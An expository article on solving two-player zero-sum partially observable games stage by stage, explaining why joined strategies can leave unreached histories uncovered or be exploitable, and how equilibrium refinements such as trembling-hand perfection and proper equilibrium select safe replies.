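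Buffet and colleagues show in a footnote that an equilibrium of the whole game is also an equilibrium in every remaining game that it reaches. They contrast this with a *subgame perfect equilibrium*, which must also be an equilibrium in the remaining games that other strategies would reach. The converse of their result fails in the worked game. If player 1 picks b after "right" and player 2 picks L, these rules solve the remaining game at the one occupancy state they reach at t = 1, and L minimises V*₁ at t = 0. But the rules do not form an equilibrium, because player 2 could switch to R1 and hold player 1 to −3.

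Delage and colleagues, who had all worked on the 2020 paper, later warned that simply concatenating decision rules from the last stage back to the first does not guarantee a solution that is consistent across the whole game. The resulting strategies can be exploitable. In their example, two-stage Matching Pennies, a rule can be unsafe even though no observation is missing.

### How gaps spread to later stages

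With a longer horizon, one missing instruction leads to many more. If player 1 takes action a1 at history h1 and then observes z1, the new history is (h1, a1, z1). Even if the game allows the observation, the formula for the next occupancy state can give this history a probability of zero for any of these reasons:

- h1 already had probability zero.
- Player 1's own rule never picks a1 at h1.
- Under the predicted play, player 2 never takes the actions that could lead to z1.

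Gaps arise when player 2's predicted choices leave a history unreached, and so without instructions. Player 1's own choices cause no such gaps, as in Kuhn's conversion. Once player 2's predicted choices leave a history unreached, all its continuations are unreached too, whatever the players do later.

The number of unreached histories grows quickly with the number of stages. In the earlier example, the player has three actions and two observations. If the predicted play rules out one observation at the first stage only, 3 of the 6 histories at stage 1 are unreached, and so are about 30 million of the 60 million at stage 10, even if both observations can occur at every later stage. If the predicted play rules out one observation at every stage, at most 3¹⁰ = 59,049 histories at stage 10, or about one in a thousand, have positive probability.

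Player 1 may not need instructions for all of the other histories. For example, if the rule that fills the first gap always picks the same action, histories that continue with a different action can't occur. So which later histories need instructions depends on what player 1 does at the earlier ones.

The joined strategy can lack an instruction even after player 2 returns to the predicted play. Suppose the players play the worked game twice and add up the payoffs. The planner predicts L in both rounds, so by the second round it has an instruction only for "left, left". If player 2 picks R1 in the first round and L in the second, player 1 last observes "left", as predicted, but the full history is "right, left", which has no instruction. The histories "left, right" and "right, right" have none either.

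Noisy observations can prevent some of these zero probabilities. If every observation had some chance of following every pair of actions, player 2's choices could never rule any of them out. But an instruction could still be arbitrary. Suppose player 1 sees the wrong signal one time in a hundred. Player 2's best choice is still L, so "right" now has a probability of 0.01. The stage solution at this occupancy state still doesn't restrict p, because a and b both yield 0 after L.

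Escudie and colleagues designed their solver, published in October 2026, to guard against losing histories during the calculation. It improves both players' strategies over many rounds and mixes some random exploration into their rules. Without exploration, they explain, a strategy may give some actions zero probability, and parts of the distribution the solver works on would then disappear.

### How the 2025 method treats unreached histories

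Although Escudie and colleagues' 2025 paper does not discuss unreached histories as a separate problem, two of its constructions are directly relevant to them. The theoretical construction gives a complete strategy, but the description of the practical procedure for extracting a strategy does not establish whether that strategy is complete.

In the theory, player 1 chooses a rule for an *occupancy set* rather than for a single occupancy state. The set contains every occupancy state consistent with player 1's own past rules, whatever player 2 may have done. At t = 1 in the worked game, it contains all the rows of the last table and every other division of probability among L, R1 and R2. Some of these states give "right" a positive probability, so a rule meant to work for the whole set must cover that case.

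An appendix describes how to turn a plan of this kind into an ordinary strategy. The procedure starts with the first occupancy set, copies the action probabilities for every history from the rule chosen for that set, and moves on to the next set. The appendix concludes that the strategy is "fully defined across all stages". The argument relies on defining every decision rule to cover all histories of its stage. It doesn't show that the linear program returns such a rule, and the program's variables cover only the histories reachable in one occupancy state.

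Working through a whole occupancy set is often impractical because the number of occupancy states grows exponentially with the horizon. The method therefore extracts the strategy along a single worst-case trajectory. At each stage, one linear program gives player 1's decision rule, and its dual gives player 2's most damaging response. The rule and the response determine the next occupancy state, where the procedure repeats.

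In the worked game with exact values, player 2's most damaging response at t = 0 is L. The next occupancy state then contains only "left", and the program for t = 1 has no variable for "right". The appendix does not specify how to complete the strategy at histories that the trajectory misses. Even so, the measured exploitability of the extracted strategies is close to zero on most of the smaller benchmarks. The code may fill in the missing instructions in a way the paper doesn't describe, or the missed histories may matter little in those games.

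In their later paper on the sequential approach, Escudie and colleagues separate computing values from extracting strategies. They build on a "principle of separation", under which the two tasks need not require the same information. Their new linear programs compute values faster. They keep the 2025 procedure for extracting strategies and state that extraction takes place at the level of occupancy sets, not in these programs.

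## Why can the computed value be right while the strategy is unsafe?

Even if the solver has computed every value exactly, a joined strategy that covers every history can still be exploitable, because solving a stage doesn't test whether a decision rule is safe.

Let π2* be an equilibrium strategy for player 2. A safe strategy for player 1 earns at least the game value v against every opposing strategy, including π2*. Because π2* is an equilibrium strategy, no strategy earns more than v against it. A safe strategy therefore earns exactly v against π2*, which makes it a best reply.

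A best reply to π2* is not always safe. It earns v against π2* but may earn much less against other strategies. In Matching Pennies, every strategy, including always picking heads, earns 0 on average against an opponent who picks heads half the time. Every strategy is therefore a best reply to that opponent, but only the even mixture of heads and tails is safe.

A stage solution is computed for one occupancy state, which includes the probabilities of player 2's earlier actions. Player 1's part of the solution is safe against anything player 2 does from that stage onwards, provided that player 2 has followed the predicted rules until then. If player 2 has no choices left, player 1's part only has to be a best reply to the predicted rules, so the solution can include an unsafe best reply.

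The computed value is correct because every best reply gives the same payoff against the predicted play. If both players follow their joined strategies, the expected payoff is v, whether or not either strategy is safe.

### Matching Pennies in two stages

Delage and colleagues illustrate the problem with their two-stage version of Matching Pennies, in which player 2 chooses at t = 1 without seeing player 1's choice at t = 0. Player 1 receives +1 if the choices match and −1 if they don't.

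If we leave out player 2's idle first action, player 2 has a single history at t = 1. It occurs with probability 1 whatever player 1 does, so no deviation can lead to an unreached history.

Let p and q be the probabilities with which player 1 and player 2 pick heads. The expected payoff to player 1 is

V(p, q) = (2p − 1)(2q − 1).

Player 1's equilibrium rule is p = 1/2. At the occupancy state that follows from it, the first factor of the payoff is zero, so the payoff is 0 for every q. Any rule for player 2 therefore solves the last stage, including a deterministic one. But if player 2 always picks heads, player 1 can switch to heads at t = 0 and win every time, so player 2 loses 1 instead of 0.

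| Player 2's probability of heads, q | Payoff to player 1 if p = 1/2 | Player 1's best choice of p | Payoff to player 1 from that choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | Any | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The stage calculation uses only the second column, which is the same for every rule. The last column gives each rule's security level, |2q − 1|. Since v = 0, this is also its exploitability. Only one value of q is safe, so a solver that breaks ties arbitrarily is unlikely to find it.

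A joined strategy can therefore fail because it lacks an instruction or because it contains one that is optimal only against the predicted past. Both faults can occur in the patrol game. The guard has no instruction after an alarm. When all is quiet, if the intruder is equally likely to be at either gate, always going north solves the stage as well as any other rule, even though its security level is −1. Adding a good response to the alarm wouldn't fix this second fault.

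### The order of the maximum and the minimum

To find a safe strategy in two-stage Matching Pennies, player 2 has to fix q before player 1 chooses p:

min over q, max over p of V(p, q) = min over q of |2q − 1| = 0, attained only at q = 1/2.

The stage-by-stage calculation lets player 2 choose q with p already known:

max over p, min over q of V(p, q) = max over p of −|2p − 1| = 0, attained at p = 1/2 with any q.

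The minimax theorem guarantees that the two values are equal, but not that the same rules attain them. In the first calculation, q has to secure the value against every p, while in the second it only has to do so against p = 1/2.

In the second calculation, player 1 has no reason to deviate from p = 1/2 because player 2's reply would change in response. If p rose to 0.6, player 2 would pick tails and player 1 would lose 0.2 on average. But during play, player 2 can't observe p, so player 2 will use the rule computed for p = 1/2 even if player 1 always picks heads.

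This also explains an apparent disagreement about the occupancy Markov game. Delage and colleagues conclude that it has the same equilibria as the original game, while Escudie and colleagues argued in 2025 that the equilibria do not correspond. Delage and colleagues define a strategy as a fixed sequence of decision rules, under which the only equilibrium here is p = q = 1/2. The planner that Escudie and colleagues object to acts as if it saw the occupancy state, so it could have player 2 pick heads if p is at most 1/2 and tails otherwise. Player 1 can't earn more than 0 against this plan, so p = 1/2 and the plan form an equilibrium of the observed game. But at p = 1/2 the plan picks heads, so the rule it gives player 2 for the original game is to always pick heads.

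Escudie and colleagues therefore require a *lossless reduction* of one game to another to do more than give the correct value. It must also preserve the payoff of every pair of strategies, make the equilibria of the two games correspond, and respect what each player can observe.

The 2020 paper that described how to join stage solutions presented the result as an equilibrium. It now carries a warning that the method gives the game's value but not a safe strategy. A follow-up paper, Delage, Buffet and Dibangoye (2021), *HSVI for zs-POSGs using Concavity, Convexity and Lipschitz Properties*, also has a notice referring readers to a later paper for a clearer treatment of safety.

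### An average can hide a bad case

The gap in the stage calculation is easier to see with more than two actions. In *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, Schmid (2021) uses rock-paper-scissors, where player 1 chooses first and player 2 chooses without seeing that choice. In equilibrium, player 1 picks each option with probability 1/3, so any reply by player 2 is optimal in the remaining game.

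Suppose player 2 always picks rock. Player 1 then earns 0 after choosing rock, +1 after paper and −1 after scissors, which average to 0 with equal weights. If player 2 randomises evenly instead, player 1 earns 0 on average after each choice, so the overall average is still 0.

The stage calculation compares only averages, using the weights from the predicted play. With a different set of weights, it would reject "always rock". Player 1 controls the weights, and can raise the average from 0 to 1 against "always rock" by always choosing paper. A safe rule for player 2 has to keep player 1's payoff at or below 0 after each of the three choices.

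Schmid notes that this problem with averages doesn't arise if the opponent has made no decisions before the stage, or has only one possible private history given what both players know. In the second case, there is only one payoff to control, so there are no weights to shift. But the solver must still compute an instruction for that situation, and joining doesn't provide one for the alarm in the patrol game.

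### Local and global consistency

Delage and colleagues call a rule *locally consistent* if it belongs to an equilibrium of the game remaining from a given occupancy state, and *globally consistent* if it belongs to an equilibrium of the whole game. In two-stage Matching Pennies, every q is locally consistent at p = 1/2, but only q = 1/2 is globally consistent.

*Sound Algorithms in Imperfect Information Games* (Šustr, Schmid and colleagues, 2020) uses similar terms for programs that compute their instructions during play. Its version of local consistency is stricter because, at each history, some equilibrium of the whole game must prescribe the same action probabilities as the program. Always picking heads in two-stage Matching Pennies fails this test, because player 2's only equilibrium strategy is to randomise evenly.

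Even the stricter test doesn't ensure safety. In Coordinated Matching Pennies, the example that Šustr and colleagues use, player 1 secretly picks heads or tails. A public chance event then puts player 2 in one of two situations, s1 or s2, with equal probability. Player 2 is safe whenever their probabilities of picking heads in s1 and s2 average 1/2. For example, they can pick heads in s1 and tails in s2, or randomise evenly in both.

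If player 2 combines the first strategy's instruction for s1 with the second strategy's instruction for s2, each instruction comes from a safe strategy, but player 2 now picks heads with an average probability of 0.75. Player 1 can earn 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 by always picking heads. The two instructions have to be chosen together, even though player 2 will use only one of them in any match.

Šustr and colleagues observed this failure in an emulation of Online Outcome Sampling, a method that searches for an equilibrium during play and concentrates its samples on the current history. In Coordinated Matching Pennies, the strategies from the separate searches each had an exploitability of about 0.001. The strategy built by combining each search's instruction for its own situation had an exploitability of 0.17, even after a million iterations. The researchers had set up the searches so that they were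 likely to find different equilibria, so the experiment shows that the failure can persist but doesn't establish how large it usually is.

Šustr and colleagues define *soundness* for programs whose strategy can change from one match to the next. A program is ε-sound if, over any number of matches and against any opponent, its expected average payoff is at least as good as that of a fixed strategy from an ε-equilibrium. In an ε-equilibrium, neither player can gain more than ε by deviating. If the program always follows the same strategy, soundness reduces to ordinary exploitability.

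The toy program PlayCache shows why the distinction is needed. It plays as player 2 in Coordinated Matching Pennies. It picks heads in the first situation it meets, picks tails when it first meets the other, and stores both choices. The completed list of instructions is always safe. But the program always picks heads in the first match, so player 1 is certain to win that match by also picking heads. After that, player 1 can earn only 0 on average, because player 2 is equally likely to face the situation where it plays heads and the one where it plays tails.

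PlayCache satisfies what Šustr and colleagues call global consistency. The table compares their three levels with the local condition of Delage and colleagues.

| Condition | Requirement | Consequence for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Local consistency, Delage and colleagues | The rules solve the game remaining from one occupancy state | The strategy may be unsafe |
| Local consistency, Šustr and colleagues | At each history separately, some equilibrium of the whole game gives the same instruction | The combined strategy may be unsafe |
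| Global consistency, Šustr and colleagues | One equilibrium agrees with all the instructions used in a series of matches, but which one can depend on how the matches went | Early losses are possible, but the guaranteed average payoff approaches the value |
| Strong global consistency, Šustr and colleagues | One equilibrium agrees with the instructions in every possible series of matches | The program is sound |

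A joined strategy stays the same from match to match. Šustr and colleagues prove that global and strong global consistency coincide for programs whose strategy is fixed in this way, so a joined strategy needs a single equilibrium that agrees with all its instructions. Solving each stage correctly on its own doesn't establish that such an equilibrium exists.

### When joining is harmless

An optimal first-stage rule d1 always has some continuation c1 that makes the whole strategy safe. This follows from the proof of the Bellman equation, where the maximum over d1 can be combined with the maximum over player 1's later strategy c1. But the solver may choose a different continuation, which can make the strategy unsafe even though d1 is optimal.

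Joining is safe for player 1 if player 1 has a unique solution at every predicted occupancy state after the first stage. An equilibrium of the whole game is also an equilibrium of every remaining game it reaches, so c1 must be among the solutions at the predicted occupancy state. If player 1 has only one solution there, it is c1.

Uniqueness has to cover every history where player 1 might need an instruction. At a history that player 2's predicted choices never reach, any instruction solves the stage, so the solution isn't unique. Unique instructions at the other histories rule out bad tie-breaking there, but they don't determine what player 1 should do at the unreached ones.

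Even when the whole game has a unique safe strategy, solving it stage by stage may not find that strategy. In two-stage Matching Pennies, Player 2's only safe strategy is q = 1/2, but every q solves the last stage.

When only one player still has a choice, a unique solution must be deterministic. With the opponent's past fixed, that player faces an ordinary decision problem. If an optimal rule gives two actions positive probability at some reached history, both must be equally good there, so any other mixture of them would also be optimal. If safety requires randomising at such a history, the solution therefore can't be unique.

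When both players still have choices, a unique solution can be random. Suppose both players in Matching Pennies choose simultaneously at the last stage. That stage's only solution is for both to randomise evenly, and joining the stage rules preserves it. The two-stage version has the same payoffs, value and safe strategies. It differs only in timing, and player 2 learns nothing from the delay.

The solution must also be unique at the equilibrium occupancy state, not just at one nearby. If a solver returns p = 0.51 instead of 0.5, player 2's unique best reply is always to pick tails. The computed value is −0.02, very close to the correct value of 0, but the exploitability of player 2's rule is 1, the highest possible in this game. A small error in the value is therefore no evidence that the strategy is nearly safe.

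A solver can make solutions unique by changing the payoffs slightly, for example by adding a small bonus for randomising. At p = 1/2, the original payoff is the same for every q, so the bonus makes q = 1/2 the unique best choice. Such changes are called *regularisation*. In *Abstracting Imperfect Information Away from Two-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2023) prove that certain equilibria of regularised games avoid the mismatch between the game with announced strategies and the original game. These equilibria can be made arbitrarily close to equilibria of the unmodified game.

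Escudie and colleagues argue that a unique solution of the modified game may be highly exploitable in the original one. Gradually reducing the adjustment can help in practice, but they see no formal guarantee that it leads to an exact equilibrium. In Matching Pennies, the bonus selects the safe rule because that rule happens to be the most random one. After "right" in the game with L, R1 and R2, the most random rule would pick a and b with equal probability, which is unsafe.

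## Which unreached histories matter, and can they be filled in afterwards?

A solver could join its stage solutions first and add the missing instructions later. A late stage may have tens of millions of unreached histories, so it helps to know which of them need an instruction. Whether a history needs one depends on why it has probability zero.

### Own choices, the opponent's choices and chance

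A course of play up to stage t consists of every state, action and observation so far. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of player 1's actions, player 2's actions and the chance events. The probability of a history h1 is the sum of these products over every course of play that gives player 1 that history.

All these courses of play contain the same actions by player 1, because h1 records them. Player 1's factor is therefore the same in every term and comes out of the sum:

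P(h1) = ρ1(h1) · κ(h1, π2).

Here ρ1(h1) is the product of the probabilities that player 1's rules gave to player 1's past actions. The other factor, κ(h1, π2), is the probability that h1 would occur if player 1 took those actions with certainty and player 2 followed π2. *Value Functions for Depth-Limited Solving in Zero-Sum Imperfect-Information Games* (2019) proves this factorisation for information sets in game trees, where κ is called the counterfactual reach probability. Player 2's probabilities generally can't be factored out of the sum, because different actions by player 2 can lead to the same h1. In the worked game with L, R1 and R2, player 1's only earlier action is idle, so ρ1("right") = 1 and κ is w1 + w2, the total probability of R1 and R2.

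A history can have probability zero for three reasons, and only one of them calls for an instruction:

- If ρ1(h1) = 0, player 1's own rules prevent h1 whatever player 2 does, and the instruction may stay blank.
- If κ(h1, π2) = 0 for every π2, the game itself makes h1 impossible.
- If ρ1(h1) is positive and κ is zero for the predicted π2 but positive for some other strategy, player 2 can bring h1 about by deviating. A complete strategy must cover it.

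A solver can find the histories it must cover by replacing player 2's predicted rules with rules that give every action positive probability. Every history that some strategy of player 2 could bring about then has a positive κ. The solver still has to work forwards and fill each gap before moving on, because the instructions it adds affect ρ1 at later stages.

Suppose again that the players play the worked game twice. In the first round, player 1 always picks a after "left" and picks a with probability 0.8 after "right". Either observation can follow in the second round, so player 1 has eight possible histories there.

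| First round | ρ1 | Second-round histories that need an instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Left, then a | 1 | Both |
| Left, then b | 0 | Neither |
| Right, then a | 0.8 | Both |
| Right, then b | 0.2 | Both |

Six of the eight histories need an instruction, but the joined strategy covers only one. If player 1 always picked action a after "right" in the first round, only four would need an instruction.

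Game theorists often leave out the histories that a player's own choices exclude. The plans in *Coarse Correlation in Extensive-Form Games* (2019) omit information sets that the player's earlier choices make unreachable. *Differential Privacy in the Extensive-Form Bandit Problem* (2026) defines a *reduced strategy* only on the nodes that some play by the opponent could reach. Such a strategy still contains everything the player needs to play the game. A joined strategy leaves out more, because it covers only what one predicted opponent would do.

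### A requirement of Nash equilibrium itself

Ganzfried (2026) notes in *Polynomial-Time Computation of Extensive-Form Proper Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* that a Nash equilibrium may prescribe arbitrary behaviour after histories reached with probability zero. But that behaviour must still give the opponent no reason to deviate.

In the worked game, player 2 picks L for certain in every equilibrium, so "right" is never reached. But player 1's payoffs after R1 and R2, 4p − 3 and 5 − 6p, must still be at least 0, or player 2 would switch to one of them. Every equilibrium therefore has p in the safe range from 3/4 to 5/6.

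How freely a strategy can be filled in after an unreached history depends on how much the opponent loses by deviating to reach it. *Fast algorithms for finding proper strategies in game trees* (Miltersen and Sørensen, 2007) describes a game called Matching Pennies on Christmas Morning. Bob hides a penny heads or tails up, and Alice wins it if she guesses correctly. Before she guesses, Bob may publicly give her another penny. He never does so in equilibrium, where Alice wins half a penny on average. The game theory software Gambit returned an equilibrium in which Alice always guesses heads after a gift. Bob can then make her guess wrong by hiding the penny tails up, but the gift has cost him a penny. Any reply to the gift is therefore safe, although guessing at random would guarantee Alice an average of one and a half pennies instead of one.

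A solution can also leave an instruction partly open. Milchtaich's *Polyequilibrium* generalises Nash equilibrium to solutions that exclude some strategies without choosing among the rest. For each excluded strategy, a remaining one must do at least as well against everything the other players might still do. In the worked game, such a solution could fix L and leave p anywhere from 3/4 to 5/6. It couldn't leave p completely open, because player 2 would prefer R1 to L if p were below 3/4.

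### Choosing a reply from the unreached history alone

The simplest repair is to give every unreached history a default instruction, but none of the obvious defaults works after "right". Always picking a or tossing a fair coin has an exploitability of 1, and always picking b has an exploitability of 3. The safe choice, p = 0.8, maximises the smaller of the payoffs after R1 and R2. Choosing the reply with the best guarantee from there on works here, but doing so at every unreached history can fail, and a small poker game shows why.

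The game comes from *Behavioral Strategies in Zero Sum Games in Extensive Form* (Ponssard, 1974). Player 1 receives a high or low card with equal probability and may fold for a payoff of 0, make a small raise or make a large one. After a raise, player 2, who doesn't see the card, may drop or call. If player 2 drops, player 1 wins 1. If player 2 calls a small raise, player 1 wins 2 with a high card and loses 1 with a low card. If player 2 calls a large raise, player 1 wins 3 with a high card and loses 2 with a low card.

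In equilibrium, player 1 never makes the small raise. Player 1 earns an average of 5/3 with a high card and 0 with a low one, so the game value is 5/6. If player 1 makes a small raise anyway, the best player 2 can guarantee from that point is a loss of exactly 1, by dropping. But if player 2 always drops, player 1 can make the small raise with every low card and earn 1 instead of 0, which raises player 1's average payoff from 5/6 to 4/3. To keep that average from exceeding 5/6, player 2 must call a small raise with a probability between 1/2 and 2/3.

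Player 2 has to compare what each type of player 1 gains from the small raise with what that type would have got otherwise. Player 1 would find even a payoff of 1 attractive with a low card, but not with a high card. In the worked game, player 2 has no private information before choosing, and L always gives a payoff of 0, so the best guarantee after "right" happens to be safe.

### Subgames and beliefs

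Game theorists have developed *equilibrium refinements*, extra conditions that rule out some Nash equilibria, partly to deal with unreached histories. Reinhard Selten's first condition, subgame perfection, covers unreached parts of the game only if they are subgames. Rasmusen (2005), in *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information*, defines a subgame as starting at a node that is alone in its information set for every player, which means that everyone at that node knows exactly where they are in the game.

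In the patrol game, an alarm reveals that the intruder is at the fence, so a subgame starts there. Subgame perfection requires the guard to go to the fence with probability 1, while Nash equilibrium requires only a probability of at least 3/4. In the worked game, player 1 can't distinguish R1 from R2, so no subgame starts at "right". The only proper subgame follows L, where both actions give a payoff of 0, so every Nash equilibrium of this game is also subgame perfect.

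Another approach is to give player 1 a belief about what player 2 did. Let β be the probability of R1 given "right". Bayes' rule gives

β = w1 / (w1 + w2),

which is 0/0 when player 2 follows the predicted play. If player 1 simply assumes a value for β, the expected payoffs are 2β − 1 from a and 5 − 8β from b. They are equal at β = 0.6.

| Assumed belief | Best reply | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
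| β below 0.6 | Always b | 3 |
| β = 0.6 | Any p | Between 0 and 3, depending on p |
| β above 0.6 | Always a | 1 |

Treating R1 and R2 as equally likely, for instance, leads player 1 to pick b, the worst default. Even the right belief doesn't show which reply is safe, because at β = 0.6 every p gives the same payoff, 0.2.

Ponssard finds the same problem after the small raise. Player 2 is willing to randomise only if they assign probability 2/3 to player 1 holding a high card, but they know only that player 1 has made a mistake. Ponssard writes that how the mistake came about is "a matter of opinion and not a mathematical fact". The remaining reason for player 2 to give the equilibrium reply is that it discourages player 1 from making the small raise in the first place.

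A *sequential equilibrium* specifies players' beliefs as well as their strategies. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Sequential Equilibria*, require every decision to be part of an optimal strategy for the rest of the game, given the player's beliefs about what has happened. This applies at every information set, including those off the equilibrium path.

The beliefs must also be *consistent* with the strategies. Kreps and Ramey (1987) explain in *Structural Consistency, Consistency, and Sequential Rationality* that beliefs off the path come from limits of strategies in which every action has positive probability, so Bayes' rule gives a definite belief for each of those strategies. In the worked game, this condition allows any β. For example, to get β = 0.9, player 2 could pick R1 with probability 0.9ε and R2 with probability 0.1ε, with ε shrinking to zero.

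The other conditions restrict both p and β. Player 2 must prefer L, so p must lie between 3/4 and 5/6, and player 1 is willing to use such a p only if β = 0.6. Sequential equilibrium therefore adds a belief to each Nash equilibrium of the worked game but doesn't narrow the range of p. A solver that chose β first and then computed a best reply would still miss the requirement that player 2 prefer L.

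In *Agnostic Sequential Rationality*, Milchtaich (2023) objects that off-path beliefs can be largely arbitrary and proposes a stricter concept, *agnostic sequential equilibrium*, in which a strategy must be optimal under every consistent belief. The worked game has no such equilibrium, because only a is optimal if player 1 is certain that player 2 picked R1, and only b is optimal if player 1 is certain that player 2 picked R2. No strategy is therefore a best reply to both choices, although player 1 can still be safe against both.

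### Small mistakes by the opponent

Selten came to see subgame perfection as inadequate because it doesn't deal with every unreached part of a game. His 1975 paper, *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, therefore introduced what is now called *trembling-hand perfection*. It assumes that players sometimes make mistakes, or trembles, so every action has at least a small probability. Every history the game allows then has positive probability too, and Bayes' rule always gives a belief.

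This works only if the mistakes are modelled carefully. Suppose player 2 picks R1 and R2 with probability ε each, and L otherwise, whatever player 1 does. Player 1's expected payoff is then

ε · (4p − 3) + ε · (5 − 6p) = ε · (2 − 2p).

Player 1 maximises this by setting p = 0, so they always pick b and have an exploitability of 3. The fixed mistakes amount to a belief of β = 0.5. Reducing ε makes the expected payoff smaller but doesn't change the best reply.

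Selten's *perturbed games* set only a minimum probability for each action, as *Trembling-Hand Perfection and Correlation in Sequential Games* (2020) explains. The players choose the rest of their probabilities optimally. Suppose player 2 must give each of L, R1 and R2 a probability of at least ε. Player 2 will put the remaining 1 − 3ε on whichever choice is worst for player 1, so player 1 now maximises

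ε · (2 − 2p) + (1 − 3ε) · min(0, 4p − 3, 5 − 6p).

With ε = 0.01, player 1's best choice is p = 3/4, which is safe. It gives player 1 an average of 0.005, compared with 0.004 at p = 0.8 and −2.89 at p = 0. The small term still grows as p falls, but below 3/4 player 2 moves the free probability to R1, and player 1 loses far more than the small term can add. Requiring a minimum probability for each of player 1's own actions doesn't change this, because p = 3/4 already gives both actions much more than ε.

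Player 2's mistakes are no longer equally likely. At p = 3/4, player 1's payoff is 0 after both L and R1, so player 2 can play R1 with more than its minimum probability without lowering its own payoff. In equilibrium, R1 has probability 1.5ε and R2 has probability ε. This gives β = 0.6, the only belief at which player 1 is willing to randomise. The calculation determines the belief and the reply together, and the reply is safe because player 2 is free to respond to p.

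The exact choice still depends on the minimum probabilities. If the minimum for R1 is twice the minimum for R2, player 1 chooses p = 5/6. If it is 1.5 times as large, every p from 3/4 to 5/6 is optimal. Selten's definition requires only that a strategy be a limit of equilibria from at least one sequence of perturbed games, so every safe p in this game is trembling-hand perfect. Some computational work uses a narrower version that gives every action the same minimum, which would select p = 3/4 here. *Smoothing Method for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium* (2017) does this for simplicity, and *Last-iterate Convergence to Trembling-hand Perfect Equilibria* (2022) does it too.

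Every trembling-hand perfect equilibrium is also sequential. In *On the Equivalence Between (Quasi-)Perfect and Sequential Equilibrium*, Pimienta and Shen show that the two concepts coincide for almost all choices of payoffs. Zero-sum payoffs are a special case that such a result may not cover, but both concepts allow the same values of p in the worked game.

### Mistakes that depend on their cost

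At p = 3/4, player 1 is safe but gains nothing if player 2 picks R1. Other models of mistakes lead to a reply that leaves player 2 worse off after either deviation.

One of them sets a minimum for the unreached history as a whole. *E-Bayesian Solutions of Zero-Sum Games in Extensive Form* (Ponssard, 1974) credits this idea to John Harsanyi. In the poker game, player 1 must make the small raise with a total probability of at least ε but may choose how often to do so with each card. As ε shrinks, player 2's best reply approaches calling with probability 5/9, which is inside the safe range of 1/2 to 2/3. In the worked game, the same requirement on "right" lets player 2 divide ε between R1 and R2. Player 1 must then maximise the smaller of 4p − 3 and 5 − 6p, which gives p = 0.8.

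Roger Myerson's *proper equilibrium* instead assumes that worse mistakes are much rarer. Ganzfried studies a version that applies this condition separately at each information set, where the probability of a worse action can be at most ε times that of a better one.

This condition also selects p = 0.8. If p were lower, R1 would reduce player 2's payoff by less than R2 and would be a far likelier mistake. Player 1 should then almost always pick a, which contradicts the low p. If p were higher, R2 would be the likelier mistake and player 1 should almost always pick b, which contradicts the high p. The two mistakes reduce player 2's payoff equally only at p = 0.8, so player 2 can then make them in the 3 to 2 ratio that keeps player 1 willing to randomise.

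Miltersen and Sørensen compute a proper equilibrium of this kind, defined over whole plans, with a sequence of linear programs. In the worked game, their first program finds the game value of 0. The next identifies R1 and R2 as choices that can cost player 2 something against a safe strategy. A further program then maximises the smaller cost:

maximise t, subject to 4p − 3 ≥ t and 5 − 6p ≥ t.

The solution is p = 0.8 and t = 0.2. Under proper equilibrium in the Christmas game, Alice also guesses evenly after a gift, because she expects Bob to behave rationally in every other respect.

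| Model of player 2's mistakes | Probabilities of R1 and R2 | Player 1's p |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed and equal | ε and ε | 0 |
| Equal minimum for each choice | 1.5ε and ε | 0.75 |
| Minimum for "right" as a whole | 0.6ε and 0.4ε | 0.8 |
| Costlier mistakes are much rarer | In the ratio 3 to 2 | 0.8 |

*Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) also uses small opponent mistakes to choose among equilibria when re-solving during play.

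Equilibrium refinements can require instructions that a complete strategy doesn't need. In an example from Ganzfried, player 1 chooses between Out, which pays 1, and In. After In, player 1 chooses between G, which pays 1, and B, which pays 0. A player who always chooses Out is guaranteed 1 without deciding between G and B. But if player 1 might choose In by mistake, the later choice matters. Ganzfried's version of proper equilibrium requires G after In, and it requires Out at the start because a player who chooses In might then choose B by mistake.

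As the mistakes become rarer, the probability of choosing In and the probability of choosing In followed by G both approach zero. Dividing one limit by the other would give 0/0 again. Ganzfried's algorithm instead takes the limit of the ratio of the second probability to the first, which is 1, so the strategy still specifies G after In.

### Completing the rest of a strategy

To complete a joined strategy after the fact, a solver can keep the existing instructions fixed and choose the missing ones to maximise the security level:

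max over the missing instructions, min over π2 of V(π1, π2).

If the result is v, the completed strategy is safe. If the existing instructions are exploitable, as with the guard who always goes north when all is quiet, the result may stay below v.

The solver generally can't fill the gaps one at a time, because a deviation may lead to several unreached histories. Suppose that after R1 or R2 in the worked game, player 1 also sees a green or blue light with equal probability. Let pG and pB be the probabilities that player 1 picks a after green and after blue. Player 2 doesn't know the colour when choosing between R1 and R2, so only the average of pG and pB affects player 2's expected payoff. Always picking a after green (pG = 1) is safe if pB = 0.6, because the average is 0.8, but unsafe if pB is also 1.

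A refinement of the whole game would settle all the missing instructions together. Ganzfried lists nine refinements computable for two-player zero-sum games in time polynomial in the size of the game tree, but the tree grows exponentially with the horizon. Choosing the instructions by any of these methods means working through the opponent's deviations across the tree, which is much of the work that solving one predicted occupancy state at a time was meant to avoid.

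## How much can an opponent gain from the gap?

Whether that work is worth doing depends on how much player 1 could lose without it. An opponent who deviates usually loses some payoff, then gains if player 1 replies badly. Exploitability is the opponent's gain minus that loss.

### Gain minus cost

Let π1 be player 1's joined strategy with its blanks filled in some way, and let π1ˢ be a safe strategy. If player 2 plays π2, define

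- gain = V(π1ˢ, π2) − V(π1, π2), which is what player 2 wins because player 1 uses π1 instead of the safe strategy, and
- cost = V(π1ˢ, π2) − v, which is what player 2 would give up by playing π2 against the safe strategy.

The cost is never negative, because a safe strategy earns at least v. The gain minus the cost is v − V(π1, π2), the amount by which player 1 falls short of the game value. The exploitability of π1 is the largest value of this difference over all π2.

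In the worked game with L, R1 and R2, the strategy that picks a with probability 0.8 after "right" is safe and earns 0.2 after either deviation. Each deviation therefore lowers player 2's payoff by 0.2.

| Player 1's reply to "right" | Deviation | Gain | Cost | Gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always a | R1 | −0.8 | 0.2 | −1 |
| Always a | R2 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Always b | R1 | 3.2 | 0.2 | 3 |
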